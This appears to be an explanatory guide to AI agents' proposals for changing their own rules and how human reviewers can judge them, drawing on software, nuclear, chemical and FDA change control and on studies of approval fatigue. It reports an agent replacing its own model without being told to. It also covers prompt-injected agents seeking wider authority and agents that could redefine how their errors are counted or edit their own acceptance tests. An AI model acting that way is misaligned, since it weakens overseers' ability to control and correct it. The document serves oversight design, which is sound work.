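# Writing self-modification proposals that a human reviewer can judge well

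## What a self-modification proposal is and what the reviewer has to decide

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by using tools over many steps. A plain chatbot can only answer a question about a flight, but an agent can look up the booking, move the passenger to a later flight, issue a refund and write to the passenger about it. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system as a model coupled with prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Most of those parts are text or settings, which an agent with the right tools can edit. The survey uses "self-improvement" to mean an update to the system that the agent itself brings about.

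A *self-modification proposal* is an agent's request to change its own *rules*, meaning whatever lastingly governs its behaviour. These rules include the agent's instructions, memory (notes that carry over between sessions), skills (written procedures for a kind of task), tool definitions, permissions and, in some systems, the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The change takes effect only if a person, the *reviewer*, approves the proposal. The reviewer can also return it for more work or reject it.

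In an invented example, an airline's service agent handles 2,000 cancellations a month. It sometimes cancels a booking without asking, for example when a passenger only wanted to know what a cancellation would cost. The agent now proposes the rule "confirm with the customer before any cancellation", and somebody at the airline has to decide what to do with it. The rule is short and sounds obviously right, so a busy reviewer could approve it in a couple of seconds. But whether it is right depends on information the rule leaves out, including how often the agent cancels without asking and which cancellations "any" covers.

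An agent that can change its rules may do so without asking. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, which the AI security company Irregular published in September 2026, reports experiments in which a coding agent with a routine maintenance task replaced the model it ran on without being told to. Requiring a proposal lets a person look at such a change before it reaches anyone else.

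### What agents change freely and what they ask for

Products in 2026 differ in which changes agents can make freely and which they must propose. NanoClaw runs each agent in a container, an isolated environment on a host computer. Its agents can submit two kinds of request, one to install software packages and one to connect a new tool server, a program that gives the agent more tools. An administrator must approve each request before anything changes. The administrator receives a card with the agent's name, the packages or the server's details, and the agent's stated reason. The card has buttons to approve, to reject, and to reject with a one-line explanation that goes back to the agent.

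The same agents rewrite their memory and standing instructions without asking anyone. These edits leave no approval trail, and the folder that holds these files is not under version control. An administrator has to read the files to find out what an agent has written, and has to edit them by hand or restore a backup to reverse a change.

On NanoClaw, then, the airline's agent could add the rule "Confirm with the customer before any cancellation" without proposing it first, because the rule is a standing instruction. To install a package for converting images, the agent would have to wait for an administrator. This division makes sense for security, since packages and tool servers bring in outside code. But it reflects the danger to the computer more closely than the effect on passengers.

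OpenClaw, a personal-assistant agent, allows freer edits. According to OpenClaw's *Skill Workshop*, the agent's changes to skills it has written for itself apply immediately by default, though the software first saves the previous version so the user can undo the change. The criteria for a change in OpenClaw's *Self-learning* are fairly narrow. A background review of a conversation may edit a skill after a correction to the agent's method, after trial and error revealed a non-obvious method, or when a skill has a wrong, missing or outdated step. But no person sees the edit before it takes effect unless the owner turns on a mode that makes these reviews save drafts instead.

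That mode has changed over time. According to ClawDocs' *Skill Workshop*, an unofficial guide, a beta release in October 2026 removed OpenClaw's queue of proposals. The current official documentation again lists draft review as an option.

Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, also writes its own skills without approval by default. Nous Research's *Skills System* describes an optional gate that holds every write to a skill until a person approves it. The person can read a one-line summary of the change or a full *diff*, which shows line by line what the change adds, removes and alters. Memory has the same kind of gate. One reason Nous Research gives for turning the gate on is that small models can misjudge what they have learned. By default, then, all three products let an agent change its own instructions or procedures without approval, and anyone who wants the agent to propose such changes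 first has to set that up.

Rules also differ in how strictly they are enforced. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the program around the model enforces the permission rules. Anthropic explains that instructions affect what the model tries to do but don't change what the program allows. The airline's rule could take either form. An instruction should make the agent ask more often, though the agent may still sometimes cancel without asking. If the rule were a permission, the booking system would refuse any cancellation that lacks a recorded confirmation from the customer. The same seven words could describe both, so a reviewer who mistakes the instruction for the permission will approve a weaker rule than they think.

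### A rule compared with a single command

Agents also ask permission for single actions, such as running a command or sending an email. On a screen, these requests can look much like self-modification proposals, with a short description and a button, but they differ in how long the reviewer's decision stays in effect. On elvex, a platform for building agents, a user can tell an agent to update its rules in the middle of a conversation, and the agent drafts a change for the user to accept or reject. According to elvex's *Understanding the Self-Improvement Feature*, an accepted rule becomes part of the agent's configuration and applies in all subsequent conversations. In one of its examples, a complaint about a single conversation leads to a rule that the agent should ask clarifying questions whenever a request is ambiguous.

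NanoClaw makes the same distinction in its approvals. An agent can install a package for the current session without permission, but it needs an administrator's approval to add the package to the image, the template from which its later sessions start.

A request about one action can easily turn into a rule. According to Anthropic, a person who chooses "don't ask again" when Claude Code requests permission to run a shell command approves that command permanently for that project, though they were probably thinking only about the request in front of them.

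A supervisor at the airline who approves one cancellation can open the booking and read what the passenger wrote, but a reviewer who approves the agent's rule is deciding about 24,000 cancellations over the coming year. If the rule makes things worse in only one case in a hundred, 20 passengers a month will be worse off. So the reviewer has to forecast the rule's effects, and may have little to go on beyond the incident that prompted the proposal.

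### How it differs from a person's change request

An agent's proposal can go through the same channels that organisations already use for other change requests. Warp, a company that makes tools for programmers, runs an observer agent on a schedule. The observer compares what a working agent suggested with how people responded, and proposes a small edit to the working agent's skill. Anthropic's *How Warp builds self-improving agents on Claude* describes how the edit can then go through ordinary code review, like a change from a human programmer.

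Unlike a programmer who proposes a change to billing software, an agent that proposes a change to its own rules is diagnosing itself, so whatever caused the fault may also have shaped the diagnosis. Suppose the airline's agent cancels without being asked because it reads questions about cancelling as instructions to cancel. If it reviews its old conversations to find out what went wrong, it may misread them in the same way and count some of the unwanted cancellations as properly authorised. An observer agent like Warp's partly separates the proposal's author from the agent being changed, but if both run on the same model, they may well make the same mistake.

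Chen (2026), in *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, offers some evidence of how this can go wrong. Models repeatedly rewrote skills that human experts had written, with no feedback and no task to try them on. Agents built on the same models then used the rewritten skills. Every model did worse on every benchmark, and after thirty rounds the average drop on SkillsBench was 15 percentage points. Rewriting made each skill more like what the model would have written from the topic alone, and the skills first lost the expert knowledge that the model would not have supplied itself. Restoring that knowledge recovered much of the lost performance.

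This is a harsh setting, and an agent that starts from a real complaint has more information to work with. But the loss can be hard for a reviewer to spot, because an edit that removes such knowledge can look like tidying up. The model that made the edit is also in a poor position to notice what is missing. Someone who knows the trade might notice, provided they can see what the edit removed.

An agent may also misdescribe itself. When the airline's agent explains why it cancelled a booking, the model writes that explanation after the event, and it may not match the process that led to the cancellation. The reviewer cannot tell from the explanation alone whether it is accurate. Claims about the future are even less reliable. Irregular found the effects of changing a model's weights difficult to characterise fully, and an agent that makes such a change has no obvious way to give its reviewer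 a complete account of it.

The reviewer also has to consider what the agent stands to gain from its own proposal. Some proposals would let the agent do more without asking, and approving one removes later chances for a person to catch a mistake. An agent may want more discretion for ordinary reasons, as people do in their jobs, but its request may also in effect come from an attacker. NanoClaw's developers point out that an agent compromised by prompt injection (an attacker's instructions, hidden in text that the agent reads) would ask for just this kind of expansion.

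In *What Happens When AI Aligns Itself?*, Naam (2026) let models edit the documents that set out their guiding principles. Every model tested added rules to make itself more honest, to protect people from harm more diligently, and to put the wellbeing of users and society above the interests of the company that made it. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that agents left to themselves mostly write rules in their own favour. But even well-meant edits can change whose interests an agent serves, and the people responsible for it may want a say in that.

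The airline's proposal is easy to judge in this respect because a duty to confirm gives the agent less freedom. If the agent had asked to issue refunds without a supervisor's approval, the reviewer would have to weigh faster refunds against the loss of a human check, even if the agent's record with refunds was excellent so far.

### The two errors, and what judging well means

A change is good if the agent will do its work better in future cases under the new rules than under the present ones, after the reviewer has accounted for unwanted effects elsewhere and any loss of human control. A flawed rule can therefore be a good change if it replaces a worse one, while even a sensible-sounding rule can be a bad change. The reviewer of the airline's proposal may agree that the agent should never have cancelled that booking, and that asking customers is generally a good idea, but still not know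 whether this rule would improve on what the agent does now.

The reviewer can go wrong by approving a bad change or by rejecting a good one. A bad rule affects every case it covers until someone notices and removes it. Rejecting a good rule lets the old fault continue, so passengers who only wanted a price keep losing their bookings. This second error is easier to overlook because nothing happens on the day of the decision. Later complaints look like the earlier ones, and nobody traces them to a rejected proposal. Which error does more harm depends on the rule. A needless confirmation question probably causes some irritation and delay, while a bad permission to issue refunds could lose real money before anyone looked. Returning a proposal avoids both errors for the moment, but it takes more work and leaves the present rules in force meanwhile.

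Test scores may not be reliable enough to settle whether a proposed change is good before it reaches a reviewer. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Ren (2026) examined seven methods in which a model proposes changes to an agent's prompts, skills or memories and an automatic selection step keeps the ones that score higher. The study used six models and more than ten million model calls. Some of the proposed changes were helpful, but the scores were so noisy that selection was no better than random at telling helpful changes from harmful ones, and errors built up from round to round. No human reviewer took part, so the study doesn't show whether a person would do better. It does suggest that the hard part of letting agents improve themselves is often recognising an improvement, which is the reviewer's task.

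*Judging well* therefore means separating the two kinds of proposal: approving good changes much more often than bad ones. One simple way to write it is as a difference between two rates,

P(approve | good change) − P(approve | bad change),

which is 1 for a reviewer who never errs and 0 for one whose decisions have nothing to do with the merits.

A high approval rate does not show that a reviewer judges well. A better measure is the share of good proposals the reviewer approves minus the share of bad ones. Suppose an agent submits 100 proposals, of which 60 are good and 40 are bad. One reviewer approves 90 of them, 54 good and 36 bad. That is 90% of each kind, so the difference is zero. This could be the result of habit, since people who see many requests may start to approve them without reading. A second reviewer approves only 60 proposals, 54 good and 6 bad, for a difference of 0.90 −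 0.15 = 0.75. A low approval rate does not show good judgement either. A third reviewer who approves 6 good proposals and 4 bad ones has approved 10% of each kind, and also scores zero. To measure the difference for a real reviewer, someone has to know independently which proposals were good, and the log of approvals and rejections does not contain that information.

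## What change requests contain in software, medicine and industry

People had to approve changes they had not designed and could not easily try out long before AI agents existed. When a bank updates its payment software or a chemical plant installs a new valve, someone has to decide from a written request whether to allow it. Forms and regulations list what the request must contain. Most of the items correspond to a particular way a change can go wrong, so the lists are a good starting point for a self-modification proposal.

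### Software

Many IT departments sort changes into three kinds. Standard changes are routine and low-risk, and the organisation has approved them in advance. Normal changes each need their own assessment. Emergency changes, such as urgent security fixes, get a shorter review because waiting would be dangerous. The sorting happens before anyone assesses the change, so a wrong label can lead to the wrong level of review. If the airline treated every edit to its agent's instructions as a standard change, the proposed confirmation rule would go live without anyone deciding on it.

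Larger normal changes often go to a change advisory board, a committee with members from departments such as operations and security. According to sysdesign-wiki's *CAB approval gate (anti-pattern)*, an unsigned engineering guide that argues against such boards, the request describes the change and includes a risk assessment, a rollback plan and a proposed time. A reviewer can see from the rollback plan if nobody knows how to reverse the change, and from the proposed time if it clashes with another event. For instance, the airline's agent might be due to start asking an extra question on the morning of a strike, when thousands of passengers want to cancel at once.

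People propose major new features for the programming language Rust in public documents called requests for comments (RFCs). The author explains the feature with examples, then gives enough technical detail to show how it interacts with other features and what happens in unusual cases. Under the template's "Drawbacks" heading, the author answers "Why should we not do this?" Under "Rationale and alternatives", the author compares the design with others and describes what would happen without the change. A final section lists unresolved questions.

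These sections can reveal drawbacks that an enthusiastic author would leave out and better ideas that the author never considered. One drawback of the airline's rule is that passengers who have clearly asked to cancel must say so twice. One alternative is to let passengers reverse a cancellation within an hour, which might prevent most of the harm without an extra question. Rust contributors have a reason to be candid, because the project warns that RFCs that are "disingenuous about the drawbacks or alternatives" tend to be poorly received. Anyone may comment on an RFC, but the team responsible for the relevant part of the language decides whether to accept it. Work on the feature can begin after acceptance, but the feature may still not be added to Rust.

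Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers, requires a production readiness review for new features. According to Kubernetes' *KEP-1194*, the review is meant to ensure that operators can observe and support a feature, run it safely, and disable it or roll it back if it causes failures. An early version of the review questionnaire, in Kubernetes' *Production Readiness Review Process*, begins with how to switch the feature on and off in a live cluster (a group of computers in use). The template also has headings for monitoring, dependencies on other software, behaviour at large scale and troubleshooting.

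The answers can reveal that nobody would notice if the feature failed. This could easily happen with the airline's rule, because some passengers will ask to cancel and then close the chat before the agent's question arrives, and a log of cancellations won't include them.

Several groups each review a Kubernetes proposal against their own standards, and all of them must approve it before the author can merge the code (Kubernetes, 2025). The requirements change as a feature moves from alpha to beta to general release. If the readiness review is incomplete, Kubernetes removes the feature from the coming release unless its author obtains an exception. This rule keeps reviewers from being tempted to overlook a blank field.

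### Chemical and nuclear plants

In the United States, workplaces that handle large quantities of highly hazardous chemicals must follow a safety rule on "management of change", 29 CFR 1910.119(l). Its text is in eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (the eCFR is the government's online version of federal regulations). The employer's procedures must address five points before any change:

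- the technical basis for the change
- its impact on safety and health
- modifications to operating procedures
- the time period the change needs
- who has to authorise it

When a request has to state its technical basis, reviewers can spot a change that merely seemed sensible to the person proposing it. The time period can also help them spot a temporary fix that nobody plans to remove. The item on operating procedures covers the case where a plant changes its equipment but its staff keep following the old instructions. An agent can have a similar problem. If the airline adds the confirmation rule but a separate refund skill still has the agent cancel first and explain the refund afterwards, the agent has two conflicting instructions.

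The regulation lets each employer decide who approves a change, but requires that decision in advance. The employer must also inform and train the workers whose jobs the change affects before the process restarts. At the airline, these workers might be the call-centre staff who take over when a passenger gets stuck.

The regulation exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning one that satisfies the design specification, such as a new pump that meets the old pump's specification. This works for pumps because the specification covers what matters about them. Agent instructions have no close equivalent, because no specification determines how a model will respond to a reworded sentence. Even an edit that looks like simple rewording may therefore need a test before it can safely be exempted from review.

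For nuclear plants, US regulations are more precise about which changes the regulator must see. Under 10 CFR 50.59, which appears in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the plant's operator first works out whether a change needs approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The operator must obtain a licence amendment if the change requires new technical specifications in the licence, or if it would:

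1. make an accident that the plant's safety analysis covers more than minimally more frequent
2. make a malfunction of important safety equipment more than minimally more likely
3. more than minimally worsen the consequences of such an accident
4. more than minimally worsen the consequences of such a malfunction
5. create the possibility of a new type of accident
6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a new result
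7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material
8. depart from the method of evaluation behind the plant's safety analysis

The criteria on new accidents and new results are useful because a change can create dangers that past experience doesn't cover. The passenger who closes the chat too early may believe the booking is cancelled, and then pay for a flight they never take. The agent's old conversations may contain no example of this, since the agent used to cancel straight away.

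The criterion on methods of evaluation covers how the operator shows that the plant is safe. An agent would raise the same problem if it proposed to change how its own mistakes are counted, for example by treating a cancellation as unwanted only when the passenger complains within a day. Its record would improve immediately, even if passengers were no better off.

Even when the operator concludes that a change needs no amendment, it must record why. It must also send the NRC a summary at least every two years, so the regulator can check afterwards how the operator has sorted its changes. Because the operator compares each change with the plant as earlier changes have left it, many small increases in risk could each pass as minimal and still add up. The chemical-safety regulation partly addresses this by requiring employers to update and revalidate their hazard analysis at least every five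 years. An agent that proposes several rules a week would need a full review much sooner.

The regulation gives no number for "more than minimal". In July 2026, the NRC proposed a package of reforms, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (NRC, 2026), that would let operators use a quantitative estimate of risk to show that a proposed change would make accidents or malfunctions only minimally more likely. The operator's change would also have to preserve safety margins and the plant's layers of protection. The package was still a proposal in late October, when gHale (2026), in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*, reported that a different rule was the first major change to reactor regulations to become final under the same presidential order.

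### Approving a range of changes in advance

Separate approval for every update becomes slow when a product changes often. For medical devices that contain AI, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a range of future changes together with the method for testing them. The manufacturer asks for this in a *predetermined change control plan*. The guidance in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) is not binding, although the plans themselves have a basis in statute. The current edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends the same three parts: a description of the modifications, a protocol and an impact assessment. The process works as follows:

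1. The manufacturer describes each planned modification, such as retraining the model on new data of the same type. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific modifications that the manufacturer can test. The description also covers how often updates will happen, whether software will make them automatically, and whether every device will get the same update.
2. The manufacturer writes a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing the result and releasing the update. The protocol fixes the acceptance criteria in advance. The test data should be independent of the data that the manufacturer used to build the model.
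3. In the impact assessment, the manufacturer sets out the benefits and risks of the modifications and explains how the planned tests will keep the device safe and effective.
4. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device and may ask for revisions. If problems with the plan remain, the manufacturer can withdraw it and the FDA can still authorise the device.
5. When the manufacturer later wants to make a change, it checks that the plan includes the change and then follows the protocol. If the change passes, the manufacturer documents it and releases the update without a new application.
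6. If the change falls outside the plan, the manufacturer must work out whether it needs a new application. If the change is in the plan but the manufacturer cannot follow the protocol or meet its criteria, a new application is likely to be necessary. Departing from the plan can make it illegal to sell the device.

An airline could approve some of its agent's changes in the same way. A plan might let the agent reword its confirmation question, but never drop it, if each new wording passes a fixed test. The test might consist of 500 cancellation conversations the agent has not seen before, in which it must never cancel a booking without clear consent. Even with zero failures in 500, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.6%, which would mean 12 unwanted cancellations a month.

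Advance approval saves the reviewer work, but if the reviewer approves a weak test, it can let through one bad change after another. To limit this risk, the FDA requires planned modifications to keep the device within its intended use, and a manufacturer that wants to change the plan itself generally has to apply again. The second rule is even more important for an agent, because an agent that could edit its own acceptance criteria could in effect approve its own changes.

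The NRC's 2026 proposal would allow something similar for nuclear safety calculations. An operator could change a method of evaluation without prior approval if it followed a testing programme the NRC had already approved for that method. The NRC rejected a single generic programme because reactor technologies and the methods for analysing them vary too much. An airline might likewise need separate tests for changes to cancellations and changes to refunds.

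The table compares the six procedures.

| Procedure | What the author supplies | Faults this can expose | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT change request | Description, risk assessment, rollback plan, proposed time | A change that nobody can reverse, or that clashes with other events | Often a change advisory board for large changes; standard changes already have approval |
| Rust RFC | Detailed design, drawbacks, alternatives, unresolved questions | Hidden costs, a better option, an unfinished design | The team for that part of the language, after public comment |
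| Kubernetes readiness review | Ways to disable and monitor the feature, dependencies, scalability, troubleshooting | A feature that operators cannot watch or switch off | Several groups of reviewers, who must all approve |
| Chemical safety, 29 CFR 1910.119(l) | Technical basis, safety impact, new procedures, time period, authorisation | Guesswork, outdated instructions, temporary fixes that stay | Whoever the employer's procedures name |
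| Nuclear safety, 10 CFR 50.59 | Written evaluation against eight criteria | New or greater dangers, a weaker way of measuring safety | The operator, or the NRC if any criterion applies |
| FDA change control plan | Planned modifications, test protocol, impact assessment | Changes too vague to test, standards chosen to fit the results | The FDA for the plan, then the manufacturer for each change |

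### Whether approval procedures work

Sensible questions on a form don't guarantee better decisions. The best-known evidence on this comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme on software delivery that Google acquired. DORA surveys people who work with software about how their organisation approves changes, how quickly it releases them and how often a change causes a failure, then looks for statistical relationships between the answers.

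The main result in DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, from a 2019 report, is that organisations delivered software less well when they required approval from a board or a senior manager outside the team. The researchers found no evidence that more formal external review was associated with a lower rate of failed changes. Their data also suggested that such review might do harm, because slow approval leads teams to release bigger, and therefore riskier, batches of changes less often. DORA recommends review by a colleague during development, together with automated tests. It also notes that board members far removed from a change may not understand its implications. By that reasoning, somebody who deals with cancellations every day might judge the airline's rule better than a committee would.

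Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim reported a similar result in their 2018 book *Accelerate*. As quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, they call external approval "worse than having no change approval process at all". Survey data can't support a claim that strong. An organisation may set up a board because its changes already keep failing. Respondents also report their own failure rates, and people in strict organisations may count more events as failures. A change can also work as its author intended and still be a bad idea. A needless confirmation question would not crash anything, so the airline's technical staff would probably not record it as a failed change.

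*The New Change Management*, from the research and advisory company Forrester, reports a survey with a partly similar result. Sending all changes to a board did not correlate with system availability or the rate of failed changes, but effective change management correlated strongly with availability. The latter correlation may be partly circular, if people call a process effective when their systems stay up.

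Records of actual changes avoid some of these problems. King's *Major tech changes more likely to cause incidents* reports that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) analysed more than a million changes that a sample of financial firms made to live systems in 2019. According to Out-Law News, a legal news service, 1.6% of all changes led to an incident, compared with 3.8% of major changes and 1.5% of emergency changes. The FCA suggested that firms may be more alert to risk in an emergency, so the low figure for emergency changes is not clear evidence against careful review.

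The FCA also found that advisory boards had approved over 90% of the major changes it reviewed. In some firms, the board had not rejected any changes, according to HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021). Most respondents said they were confident in their ability to assess risks, but the law firm Osborne Clarke notes that the FCA's wider findings did not appear to support this.

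A high approval rate doesn't prove that a board is careless, however, because most changes may be fine. Suppose a board receives 1,000 major changes and rejects 80. Of the 920 it approves, 35 cause incidents, which is close to the rate the FCA found. If 60 of the rejected changes would also have caused incidents, the board stopped most of the bad ones. If the board had picked its 80 rejections at random, only about three would have been bad. The firm's incident log would show the same 35 incidents in both cases, because the firm never puts rejected changes into use. A board that never rejects anything cannot filter out bad changes, though authors may still prepare more carefully because they expect a review.

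The FCA's review also has some evidence for formal oversight. Firms with longer-standing governance arrangements had higher success rates, according to Regulation Tomorrow, a blog on financial regulation. This is again a correlation, and those firms may have had more experience with their systems. Both the surveys and the FCA's review compare whole approval systems, so a designer cannot learn from them whether a drawbacks section or a rollback plan improves the reviewer's decision.

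### Which fields suit an agent

An agent can fill in many of these fields in a form that others can check. The reviewer can compare the agent's description of a change with the new text of the rule, and can have someone run the proposed tests or try switching the change off. Some fields may be easier for an agent than for a person. For example, an agent can search all its skills for instructions that conflict with a new rule, which a busy employee might well skip.

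Change requests in other fields work partly because their authors have something to lose. A Rust contributor who hides a drawback risks annoying people whose support they will need again. An engineer who gives a poor technical basis for a change may have to defend it to colleagues, and can usually remember their reasoning. The airline's reviewer can question the agent too, but the agent's answers may be no more accurate than its original explanation, and it has no career or reputation to protect if the rule turns out badly. Its list of drawbacks may contain useful ideas, but a short list is only weak evidence that the rule has few drawbacks.

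The nuclear and medical procedures depend even more on responsibility, because the applicant decides whether a change needs new approval. A plant operator must answer to the NRC for its written evaluations, and the FDA can seize devices or seek an injunction if a manufacturer departs from its plan. Nobody can hold an agent responsible in this way. If the airline approves a range of changes in advance, it should have a person or separate software run the tests and decide whether each change falls within that range. It should also name an employee responsible for each rule, who then has a reason to read the proposal closely and can answer for it if passengers complain.

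## Deciding which changes to put before a reviewer

An agent can write proposals much faster than a person can read them. If the airline's agent reviewed its conversations every night and proposed two edits each time, its reviewer would face about 60 decisions a month. Sending all of them to the reviewer may be less cautious than it looks, because people seem to judge requests less well when they see a lot of them, and some requests are hard to judge however few there are.

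### How the number of requests affects judgement

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Like the advisory boards' high approval rates, this figure doesn't prove carelessness by itself. But Anthropic also reports an experiment with 1,053 testers hired by a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more other requests.

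The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no files of their own to lose and may have been less careful than usual. But they also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% is a difference between groups of people, not a change in the same people as they tired.

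Anthropic was also arguing for its own product, an automatic checker that replaces most of these requests and that blocked 89% of the same commands. The programmer Simon Willison accepts the basic point about fatigue, but in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) he notes that the checker would still have missed 11% of the commands, and he asks for independent confirmation of Anthropic's related claims about prompt injection. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

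Too many requests can also lead people to stop reviewing altogether. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had turned off permission requests at some point or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of how agents handled files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of requests in a session.

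Real reviews provide some evidence too. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public projects, over 11,429 reviews. The reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22%. The submissions did not get smaller, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months. However, the agents' code may simply have improved, and Yu and colleagues did not measure its quality.

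A long run of approvals is therefore a poor guide to what a team can safely stop reviewing. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about how they answer agents' requests. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or time pressure, and advise designers not to treat it as a stable preference. Even if the airline's reviewer has approved 30 wording changes in a row, the airline still needs to check what those changes did before approving the next 30 automatically.

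### How the form of a request affects judgement

Claude Code can also present a plan for a piece of work before it starts. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of requests to run a command. They may reject more plans because a plan contains many choices, while most commands are routine. Rejecting a plan is also an easy way to ask for a different one before any work has begun. Anthropic does not report which of the rejected plans were bad, so the higher rate doesn't show that people judge better when an agent describes what it intends to do.

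Still, people plausibly push back more when they understand the question and have a view on it, which would explain the gap. Many command requests are hard to understand or form a view on. In 31 of the reports about file handling, the request gave the user too little information to decide. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

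A self-modification proposal can have the same defect. If the airline's reviewer receives a card that reads "Update cancellation skill, line 14", they can do little except trust it. A supervisor who knows the work can object at once to a card that reads "The agent will ask every customer to confirm before it cancels, including those who have just confirmed in the app".

### A trading agent with and without human approval

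One small case compares the same self-revising agent with and without a reviewer. Zhang and Li (2026), in *AllPath*, describe a trading agent that has run since August 2026 on a practice account, which uses live market prices but no real money. Each of its strategies is a file with four parts:

- a thesis, which gives the reason for holding the stock
- rules for buying and selling
- an authorisation level, which determines whether a rule notifies the operator, waits for approval or trades by itself
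- a status, which determines whether the system is watching the strategy at all

After the market closes, the agent reviews its day. During this review it can look things up and add to its memory, but it cannot trade, approve anything or edit a strategy file. It can change a strategy only by proposing a revision.

Code then checks three things. The strategy file must still be identical, byte for byte, to the one the agent started from. The version number must go up. The revision may change only the thesis and the rules, because the authorisation level and the status are frozen. The agent can tighten a stop-loss (a rule that sells when the price falls to a set level), but it cannot give itself permission to trade or switch off its own monitoring. The first check was added after a reviewer found, while the system was being built, that approving an old proposal could have silently undone a newer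 stop-loss.

If the revision needs human approval, the operator sees a card with these fields:

- the kind of change, the strategy and the source of the proposal
- the agent's reason for the change
- a diff of the current and proposed versions, with unchanged lines collapsed
- the frozen status and authorisation level
- buttons to approve, or to reject with an optional reason

In the demonstration card, the agent asks to raise a stop-loss on Nvidia shares from $140 to $150. It explains that a stop at $140 is now 23% below the market price and would trigger only after a crash. Cards for single trades also give the price that triggered the trade, the current price, the difference between them, the estimated number of shares and whether the market is open.

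The software recomputes the diff whenever somebody opens the card and warns if the file has changed since the agent wrote the proposal, so the operator sees what approval would do now. This is useful because people take time to decide. The first six decisions took a median of 8.8 hours, ranging from 11 minutes to 80.7 hours over a weekend.

Those six decisions came from the first period, 11 to 27 August, when every nightly revision needed approval. The operator approved four, one of which fixed a serious mistake in a limit on how much of a stock the agent could hold. The rule gave the limit as 12, meaning 12%, but the system stored percentages as decimals, so the limit could never take effect.

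The two proposals that the operator rejected had passed every check. Prices had risen above the levels at which the agent planned to buy, so it proposed buying closer to the current price. The operator thought that chip stocks move in cycles and preferred to wait for them to fall. No check on the file could settle that disagreement. Zhang and Li do not report the account's returns, so it is also unclear who was right.

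From the evening of 27 August to 2 October, nightly revisions took effect without approval if they passed the checks. The system applied 56 such revisions, each within about two minutes, and the checks rejected none. Of these, 24 were on a second account, which recorded the operator's real holdings and which the agent could not trade through. A safeguard would have restored human approval if the account had lost more than a set share of its peak value, but this never happened. Revisions from the operator's chats with the agent still needed approval. The operator approved 53 of those 57 and rejected one, and newer drafts replaced the other three.

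The 56 automatic revisions added 19 rules, and the operator later removed 11 of them, after a median of eight days. Four of the 11 were copies of a single rule that the agent added to four strategies on one night and the operator removed from all four on one day, so the removals reflect at most eight separate ideas. Zhang and Li also point out that a removal doesn't prove a rule was wrong, because the operator may have reorganised a strategy for other reasons. They interpret the removals as a sign that human review had moved to about a week after the change rather than disappeared.

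This is weak evidence about which arrangement is safer. The only operator, Zhang, is also an author of the study and explained the two rejections from memory. The two periods came one after the other, in different market conditions, and lasted seven and a half weeks in total. An operator with real money at stake might have been more vigilant, or more inclined to interfere. But the case shows that the responsible person may not want a proposal even if it passes every automatic check.

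It also suggests that automatic checks may not save the reviewer much work, since these rejected nothing. They did keep the agent's authority fixed and stop old drafts from overwriting newer rules. Some faults never reached the approval queue. Four strategies went unmonitored for days because their status was still "draft", although every page displayed them as normal. The operator found this by hand, and the system now puts a "not monitored" badge on such strategies.

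### A procedure for sorting proposals

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common way to sort an agent's individual actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo them. Code first blocks the forbidden actions, then allows the low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. A similar order works for changes to rules. As with changes approved in advance, the agent should not do the sorting itself.

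The airline should first decide what the agent may not propose through this channel. The list should include changes to the agent's permissions and monitoring, to the checks and tests its proposals must pass, and to the sorting procedure, since any of these could weaken later reviews. AllPath's frozen fields follow this principle. So does the automatic checker in Claude Code, which by default blocks the agent from changing its own permission settings, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

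The drawback of this restriction is that the agent may be right that it needs more authority. The airline's agent could still report that 300 refunds a month are waiting for a supervisor. A manager would then decide whether to write a request for more authority, which should go to whoever is responsible for refund losses.

Code should next reject proposals that aren't ready for review. It can check that a proposal starts from the current rules, changes only what it is allowed to change, doesn't repeat one that is already waiting, and comes with test results and a way to undo it. Code reviewers already want similar checks. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 of them about code written by AI. Before starting a review, 66.5% wanted the automated tests to pass and 56.9% wanted a clear description. A vague description was the most common reason for putting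 off a review, chosen by 64.9%, and about half would put off a very large change that the author had not divided into parts.

Code can confirm that a description exists, but not that it is clear or true. A proposal that fails an automated check should go back to the agent with the reason, without taking up the reviewer's time. Some of the surveyed reviewers also wanted a limit on how many AI-written changes one contributor could have open at once. With a limit of five, say, the airline's agent would have to choose its most useful proposals.

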